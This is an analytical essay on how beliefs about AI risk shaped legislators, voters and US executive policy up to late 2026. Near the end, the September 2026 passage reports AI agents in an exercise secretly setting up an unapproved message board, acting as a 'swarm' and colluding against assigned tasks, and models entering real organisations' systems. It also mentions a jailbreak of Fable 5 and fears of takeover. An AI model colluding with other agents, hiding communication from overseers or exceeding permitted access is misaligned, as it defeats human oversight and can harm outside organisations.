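Many states set up committees to study AI before legislating, and their reports show which risks they thought worth mentioning. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed all 18 reports they could find, most from 2024. They compared the reports with a catalogue of AI risks that other researchers compiled from 65 mostly academic documents.

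| Risk | Documents in the catalogue | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

No committee mentioned the danger that most worries MIRI, and only three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. The committees' concerns were much closer to those of people with the Present-harms view. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the documents in the catalogue were written to list AI's risks, while ten of the committees aimed to improve government services and had less reason to discuss superintelligence.

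The committees did not share DAIR's conclusions, though. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how fully each report discussed benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and education, and benefits scored higher overall. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture. The reports hardly discussed refusing or slowing AI adoption. New Jersey's committee argued that the state should not wait, because adopting AI would become harder the longer it delayed. Of the 35 outside participants who informed that committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. This may have affected its recommendations, but a state that already wanted to attract AI companies would also have had reason to invite people from industry.

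Legislators' bills reflect similar priorities. State legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the most common theme, with 223 bills, was government's own use of AI. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* found that the states that introduced the most AI bills were mainly Democratic-leaning states with young populations or rich states with Democratic governors. The committees did not mention catastrophe, but by June 2026, Fortune reported, states were also examining what developers must do to prevent one caused by AI.

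### Officials, the public and the people nobody asked

Officials and the public seem to agree that governments should do more. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Both groups worry most about people misusing AI. Seventy-two per cent of IST's practitioners put misuse by adversaries among the three biggest threats, compared with 39 per cent who included people gradually ceding agency to AI. But the practitioners give extinction a much lower chance than the public seems to. A third of Americans told Ipsos the risk was high. The Ohio legislators and the state committees sound more hopeful about AI than the public, most of whom call it bad for society.

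None of these studies questioned a representative sample of members of Congress, their staff or senior federal officials. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of the congressional aides polled wanted a mix of federal and state rules, but this is weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. IST reached some serving officials but combined their answers with those of people who have left government.

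All of these surveys were also American, and Hatz and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for officials in other countries. The surveys don't cover China's leaders, whose beliefs matter a great deal to the argument over whether rivals would agree to a halt.

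## Does framing change what policymakers and voters attend to?

Surveys show what officials think about AI, but not whether a message caused them to think it. Randomised experiments with legislators could show this, but researchers have rarely run them. The best example on AI dates from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) describe a field experiment they ran with a leading AI think tank. They emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy and invited them to a webinar. Each office received one of six versions of the email, which paired one of three kinds of content with one of two frames.

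The narrative emails told a story, and the expert-information emails gave neutral facts with a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Half the versions of each kind used an economic frame, about technological competition, and half used an ethical one. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff give two examples of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

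The emails were randomly assigned to offices, so their content is the most likely explanation for any large difference in how the offices responded. The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it in December 2021. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and narratives by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that narratives work as well as expert information. They had expected expert information to have an advantage because the subject is so technical and governments have set up many task forces and fellowships to acquire expertise.

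Legislators engaged with the ethical frame as much as the economic one, regardless of party, even though Jacobson and colleagues' survey of 129 state legislators, taken the same month, found the parties far apart on regulation. The parties may differ in what they support but not in what they pay attention to. For example, a legislator who opposes a law on facial recognition may still want to read about a wrongful arrest.

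The 28 and 34 per cent are relative gains. If three in every hundred control offices had engaged, a 34 per cent gain would raise that to about four; if thirty had, it would raise it to about forty. The difference would matter to a think tank deciding whether to send such emails, but either result would show that content affects engagement.

A click is weak evidence that a legislator was persuaded. It may have come from an aide, and it doesn't show what the person thought after reading. Opponents of AI regulation had as much reason to look at the fact sheet as supporters did. The researchers did not measure whether the offices that clicked later sponsored bills or voted differently. The control emails also had a less interesting link, to a think tank's home page. The experiment therefore shows that legislators' offices respond to relevant material about AI, which is worth knowing but not very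 surprising.

The experiment also compared the frames only with each other, because every email used one or the other. Both frames may have attracted more readers than an unframed invitation would have, by the same amount, or neither may have attracted more. Neither frame was about extinction or loss of control, so the experiment can't show how legislators would have reacted to MIRI's argument.

Schiff and Schiff also found that legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The second finding fits agenda-setting, since a message is most likely to be noticed where nobody has dealt with the issue before. Schiff and Schiff acknowledge that these findings pose a problem for advocates, because the legislatures that most need outside information have the least capacity to read it.

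### Does public discussion lead Congress?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether members of Congress talk more about AI when the public does. He collected 4.9 million Twitter (now X) posts with the hashtag #AI, all 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, from January 2017 to December 2019. He used keyword lists to detect three frames: innovation (economic growth and productivity), ethics, and competition with other countries.

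Two series that both rise over three years will look related even if they are unrelated. Schiff therefore used statistical models that account for each series' own momentum, and tested whether weeks with unusually many public posts also had unusually many from Congress. The table shows how many more posts members of Congress wrote in a week when public posting was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much the weekly number typically varies). The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong.

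| Frame | Extra posts by Congress | Increase over the usual level | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts about AI | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, a similar rise in posts by Congress was associated with only 2.4 per cent more posts by the public. A second model, which covered the public, Congress and the newspaper together and allowed for delays of up to two weeks, gave similar results. In that model, the public accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

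The public seems to lead Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. Schiff offers two explanations for the missing effect on ethics. Members of Congress may respond to the public only when it raises topics they already want to discuss. Or the public, at least the part that posts about AI, may have cared more about innovation than about ethical risks. The post counts support the second explanation, since about 19 per cent of public posts used the innovation frame and only 5 per cent used the ethics frame. People who post with #AI are an unusual group, and many of them probably work in technology or sell it. For competition, Schiff suggests that members of Congress may rely on military and foreign policy experts instead.

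The difference between innovation and ethics may also be partly noise. Members of Congress wrote only about two posts a week in each frame. The p-values imply that each estimate has a standard error of a little under 0.2 posts. The estimates differ by 0.20, and if they are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.26. Only one result passed the usual test of significance, but the data are consistent with the public having had the same influence on both. Schiff says that the ethics effect comes close enough to significance in some cases that the public could have some influence.

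The study shows more clearly that Congress's interest in ethics did not come mainly from this public. The share of congressional posts about AI that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, overtaking innovation. Over the same period, the share of the public's posts about AI that mentioned ethics rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Academics, campaign groups and journalists are more likely sources.

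Schiff warns that even the stronger results don't prove causation. A product launch or a scandal could prompt both the public and Congress to post in the same week, and the models don't include such events. He notes that the influence appears to run in only one direction, which makes a shared cause somewhat less likely. But members of Congress post about AI far less often than the public does, so a shared event could easily change their total by a larger percentage than the public's. Posting also takes less effort than anything else a politician can do about AI.

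### Briefing British parliamentarians about extinction

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, seeks politicians' support by talking to them explicitly about extinction. It began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, without any previous contacts. Andrea (2026), writing for the organisation on LessWrong, says that its staff often meet lawmakers who had never heard of the danger and who leave the meeting as supporters.

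In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza (2026) and a co-author counted 125 signatories to ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign, 48.5 per cent signed.

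These figures imply that the briefings did not persuade all 125. A success rate of 48.5 per cent over about 160 meetings would produce roughly 80 signatures. The rest presumably signed by email or were willing before the meeting started, and the rate excludes both groups.

The statement also commits its signatories to less than the campaign's aims would suggest. It says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true even if they are wrong about the risk. It also says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and it asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. A Labour MP with no opinion about extinction could sign it to hold ministers to that promise. lgonza rates this as a demanding request because it asks politicians to back a specific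 position by name, and few had done so on this subject before. That seems fair, but signing the statement is still a long way from supporting MIRI's halt.

The campaign has produced some parliamentary activity. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with drafting help from the organisation. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored it. It would let the responsible minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency reasonably likely to cause severe, large-scale harm. It would also require a report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. As of May, the Commons had not considered the amendment.

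This is the clearest case in this section of a frame leading to a proposal that fits it. It is hard to believe that eleven MPs would have put forward this particular text in March 2026 without a briefing. But the campaign's results can't show how many of the 125 would have come to support regulation anyway. AI improved quickly during those sixteen months and was constantly in the news, and the politicians who agreed to meet were probably more interested in it than those who ignored the email.

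lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians, while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, won 87 MPs in about a year. These comparisons are about speed. They show that ControlAI gathers signatures efficiently, but a control group would have to consist of similar politicians whom nobody from ControlAI had contacted. The comparison is not neutral either. lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they gave ControlAI a chance to comment on the draft. They say so openly, and invite criticism.

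A better test would not be difficult to run. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random, so he could compare legislators who had been briefed on a bill with colleagues who had not. ControlAI wants to reach every lawmaker eventually, so it could invite a randomly chosen half first and, after six months, compare what the two halves have said and signed. It could do this in the United States and other G7 countries where it plans to expand, since most legislators there have not yet met its staff.

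Even a proven effect on backbenchers wouldn't mean that ministers listen. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI that British ministers held with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, and ControlAI concentrates on Parliament, so the figures don't show whose arguments persuaded ministers. But they suggest that the people who write government bills hear mostly from companies.

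### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics with the Present-harms view think campaigns like ControlAI's can do damage even when they fail to pass a law, because they take legislators' time away from problems like wrongful arrests. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and sets out to answer it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords, which later held those two debates, also concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

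Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the critics' reasoning from opinion pieces and interviews. The argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
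- It lets AI companies frame the debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

For each effect attributed to talk of existential risk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow about eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were already powerful, and tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several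 about deepfakes. They also argue that attention isn't a fixed quantity. Interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew while fear of extinction spread, and AI ethics organisations kept their funding.

They concede there could be trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present systems may prioritize cleaning racial bias out of training data, which may be almost useless to someone worried about superintelligence.

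This analysis is useful, but it is stricter with the critics than with their opponents. Because nobody has shown causation, Swoboda and colleagues reject the claim that fear of extinction made investment grow. Yet they treat growing interest in present harms as evidence against distraction. ChatGPT made people more interested in every aspect of AI, so interest in present harms might have grown faster if extinction had taken up less of the conversation, and the growth alone can't rule that out. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute.

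The critics' evidence is no stronger. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold, poorly supported claims. They say the narrative is already shaping policy, and cite the bill Newsom vetoed, which critics accuse of steering American debate towards speculative threats. Both sides use this bill as evidence. It occupied legislators for months, which supports the critics, but it failed while bills on deepfakes passed, which supports Swoboda and colleagues. Oddly, Bareis and colleagues also name Andreessen among those who helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, though his essays and manifesto attack the idea.

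Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument directly in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about present dangers or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style stayed constant. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

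The extinction headlines did what one would expect. They increased ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On present harms, the results were mixed:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
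| Capability, 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact, 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance, so the researchers adjusted the p-values to make the test stricter. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is what the critics would predict, but it narrowly failed the adjusted test and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The only clear effect on present harms went the other way, which suggests that frightening headlines may make people slightly warier of AI in general. Participants in every group rated AI as more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

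This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. But each participant could rate every risk highly, whereas real distraction happens when people have to choose, as a legislative committee does when it has time for only one hearing. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which comes closer to such a choice, but they judged the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. The participants were also members of the public who had read a few headlines minutes before answering. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas.

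Schiff and Schiff's method could test whether warnings about extinction draw legislators' attention away from AI's present harms. Researchers could send material about extinction to some legislative offices and nothing to others, then offer all of them a briefing on facial recognition a month later. If the first group accepted less often, that would support the critics. On present evidence, the strong version of the critics' claim is probably wrong for voters, and nobody knows whether it is right for legislatures.

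### Which messages move voters

Some people who fear catastrophe also think campaigners should talk about it less, but for the opposite reason from the critics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that campaigners should start with harms people already recognise.

A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

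Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came second and were the most consistent. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three are plausible, but the researchers admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI. They also point to Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the famous open letters and summits and rose in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. They acknowledge that search figures are volatile and easily affected by the news.

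The test measured less than the word "mobilise" suggests. Participants said which messages would be more likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition, but nobody checked whether they did. The method also yields only relative scores, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade more people than no message at all. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups raise a problem for the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

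Another experiment, by Heinrich and Witko (2024), did find that framing automation as a cause of job losses increased support for regulating AI, though among people who knew more about technology. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, whose own evidence comes from a representative American survey in 2023. In that survey, people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some systems, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to.

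The survey shows only that fear and support for bans are correlated, not that one causes the other. Someone who already disliked technology companies might report both. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raise fear, but a brief rise in fear might not change policy preferences.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by familiar harms will also help against catastrophe. For example, public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They concede that legislators might stop at parental controls and age limits. If they are right, the two camps have less reason to compete for attention than either thinks. However, their message test supports only the first step, getting people interested.

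A long argument in person may work differently from a one-line message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares wrote the study together, so Soares helped measure his own persuasiveness.

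About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose by about six percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which exaggerates the change. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

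People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This fits Field's experiment, in which short warnings had no significant effect on AI experts, and it would help explain ControlAI's success with politicians who had never heard the argument.

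Kestin and Soares mention most of the reasons to be careful with this result. The audience was self-selected, and there was no control group. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the remaining answers would overstate the effect. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. The study is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can shift newcomers who are already willing to listen, but almost no evidence about anyone else.

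### Which step from belief to law each study tests

Each of these studies addresses only one or two of the steps by which beliefs become law. A frame can also influence law indirectly through voters, if it changes what they believe or want and they then pressure legislators.

| Study | Step it tests | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | From a message to legislators' attention | Offices that received different emails at random |
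| Schiff | From the public's attention to Congress's | Numbers of posts from week to week |
| lgonza on ControlAI | From a frame to legislators' public support, and then to a proposal | Other campaigns, with no control group |
| Hoes and Gilardi | From a frame to voters' beliefs about risk | People who read different headlines at random |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | From a frame to what voters say would make them act | Each person's choices among messages |
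| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | From an argument to listeners' beliefs | The same people before and after |
| Bullock and colleagues | From voters' beliefs to the policies they want | Different people's answers to one survey |

None of these studies tests whether officials' private beliefs produce the frames they use, or whether a proposal that fits a frame is more likely to become law. Researchers can't randomly assign beliefs to presidents, so evidence on both questions has to come from the record of what particular governments said and did, and in what order.

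## How have views of AI shaped policy in the United States?

A view of AI is more likely to have shaped an American policy if officials expressed it before they adopted the policy, and if it explains the policy better than other influences at the time, such as an accident, lobbying or news from China.

### From the extinction statement to Biden's order

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei all signed it. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute had organised an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) finds that safety fears have taken over the public debate at least once a year since then.

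President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. He used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry, to make companies tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and share the results of their safety tests. Cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The drafters defined the models that worried them as those that could help with weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. The last of these dangers comes directly from the Catastrophic-risk view.

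But most of the order dealt with other subjects, such as discrimination, workers, privacy and consumers. The White House had addressed several of these in its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the government restricted sales of advanced chips to China the same month. So the government already had policies on present harms and rivalry with China before the extinction statement. ChatGPT probably prompted both the statement and the order.

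Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, gave reporters some idea of what moved the president, who had seen fake images of himself, heard cloned voices, and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. The order also addressed a mixture of present and imagined harms. Its rules on reporting and testing the largest models most likely came from the extinction warnings, since the 2022 blueprint did not cover loss of control. These rules were modest. By Kaplan's figures, they would not have covered most of 2026's Claude models.

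### Repeal, Paris and the Action Plan

In July 2024 the Republican Party's platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, calling it "dangerous" and saying it hindered innovation. Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump the same month. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A year later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, described the speech as an attempt to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race". The plan treated winning as necessary for both security and the economy, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils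 AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order is the closest match between a view and a policy in the whole period. Republicans announced their view, won an election and did what they had promised, with no accident in between that might also explain the repeal. But Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders that first day, so he might have revoked this one whatever he thought about AI. His supporters also included investors who wanted fewer rules. The Paris speech and the Action Plan came after the repeal, so they can't have caused it, but they explained it and guided later decisions such as Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

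Despite its accelerationist image, the Action Plan included testing the most advanced models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. Few people paid attention to this until a model appeared that could hack.

### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, justifies the June executive order on the grounds that advanced models can find unknown flaws and carry out complex attacks with little human help.

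*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in May the White House abruptly postponed the signing of an executive order on AI after it had already invited AI executives to the event. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the May draft with the order Trump signed on 2 June. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer could share it with other partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed up to 30.

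Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government early access and to choose, together with officials, which other organisations get the model next. In the opening paragraph, Trump refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and a later clause rules out using the section on these models to create a mandatory licence.

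Mythos can explain why the order came when it did, but the administration's general view of AI cannot, because that view did not change between January 2025 and June 2026. The view explains the order's form better than its timing, since the order is voluntary and includes a promise not to license. Industry pressure probably explains the cut from 90 days to 30, although BGR's comparison shows only that the final number moved in the direction companies wanted.

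### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against hacking, on 9 June, and gave Mythos 5 to a limited group. On 12 June it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick gave no reason. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

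Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's technical argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

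In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials gave a different account. They said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's stronger model, and that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. Another official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. People close to Anthropic replied that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked them to take the model down within 90 minutes. People outside those calls can't determine which account is right. If the jailbreak did what officials said, they had a reasonable case for acting quickly, but their position is weaker because they never published the evidence.

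Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* lists the company's commitments, including stronger filters against hacking requests and government access to future models before their release.

### Licensing in practice

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". OpenAI released the model more widely in July, after the administration gave what Axios called a green light.

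Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues against this approach. Conner says the government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early, and influences when everyone else does, which together amount to licensing even though no single step is a licence. Companies volunteer because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Congress never passed a law giving the president this power, and officials finished the voluntary framework in early August without publishing it. Conner imagines a president who names one party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaves out the other's.

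The Center is close to the Democrats, but critics elsewhere shared its worry. Before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, and compared the danger with China's veto over AI products. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking. On 9 September a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

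The White House denies that it runs a licensing system, and an official said in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, that it doesn't approve releases by private companies. That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's announcement, when he lifted the controls, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The critics seem right about the summer of 2026, when two leading companies held back or withdrew models until the government was satisfied. Those companies had the burden of licensing without the published criteria and right of appeal that a proper licensing system would have.

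In the same article, Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. This proposal is close to what Anthropic said it wanted.

### September 2026

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July. SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje* describes how the agents set up an unapproved message board, called themselves a swarm, and helped one another even when this meant failing their assigned task. Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own tests and reported three cases in which its models, because of a configuration error, had entered real organisations' systems, believing they were still part of the exercise.

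In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced models until a new federal regulator existed, with prison terms of up to 20 years for evasion. Around the same time, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, and he thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) summarises his plan. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do at once. The US government would, if necessary, waive antitrust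 law so that American companies could agree on safety standards. Democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's. Within hours, Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call for a slower pace.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that they were the frontier, so they didn't need anyone's permission, and that lawsuits over dangerous products and customers who want predictable software already gave them reason to slow down. He suspected them of wanting rules that would bind smaller competitors, and said METR was too closely tied to Anthropic to count as independent.

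Sacks had a point about companies that ask for regulation while racing ahead, but his argument is weaker on coordination. He told the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence and, in the same post, to stop pretending they needed an antitrust exemption. An agreement between two dominant competitors to hold back their products can violate antitrust law, and an adviser's post would not protect them. Each company can slow down alone, but then it has to trust the other to do the same.

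House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a similar answer the same day. He told CNN that the companies were free to slow down but that Congress must resist an emergency moratorium, because China would then overtake the United States (TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). On NBC he called for "meaningful" regulation that would not stifle innovation (ABC Color's *Líder del Congreso de EEUU rechaza freno a la IA*, 2026).

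Trump went further on Monday, calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax in posts quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. That day he also phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on stage at a conference and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

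Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, attributes Trump's enthusiasm for AI to how well the boom suits him, with a race that America is winning, enormous buildings, a rising stock market and technology chiefs competing for his attention. This account is plausible, but it is a journalist's interpretation, and it leaves open whether Trump disbelieves the warnings about AI or finds them inconvenient.

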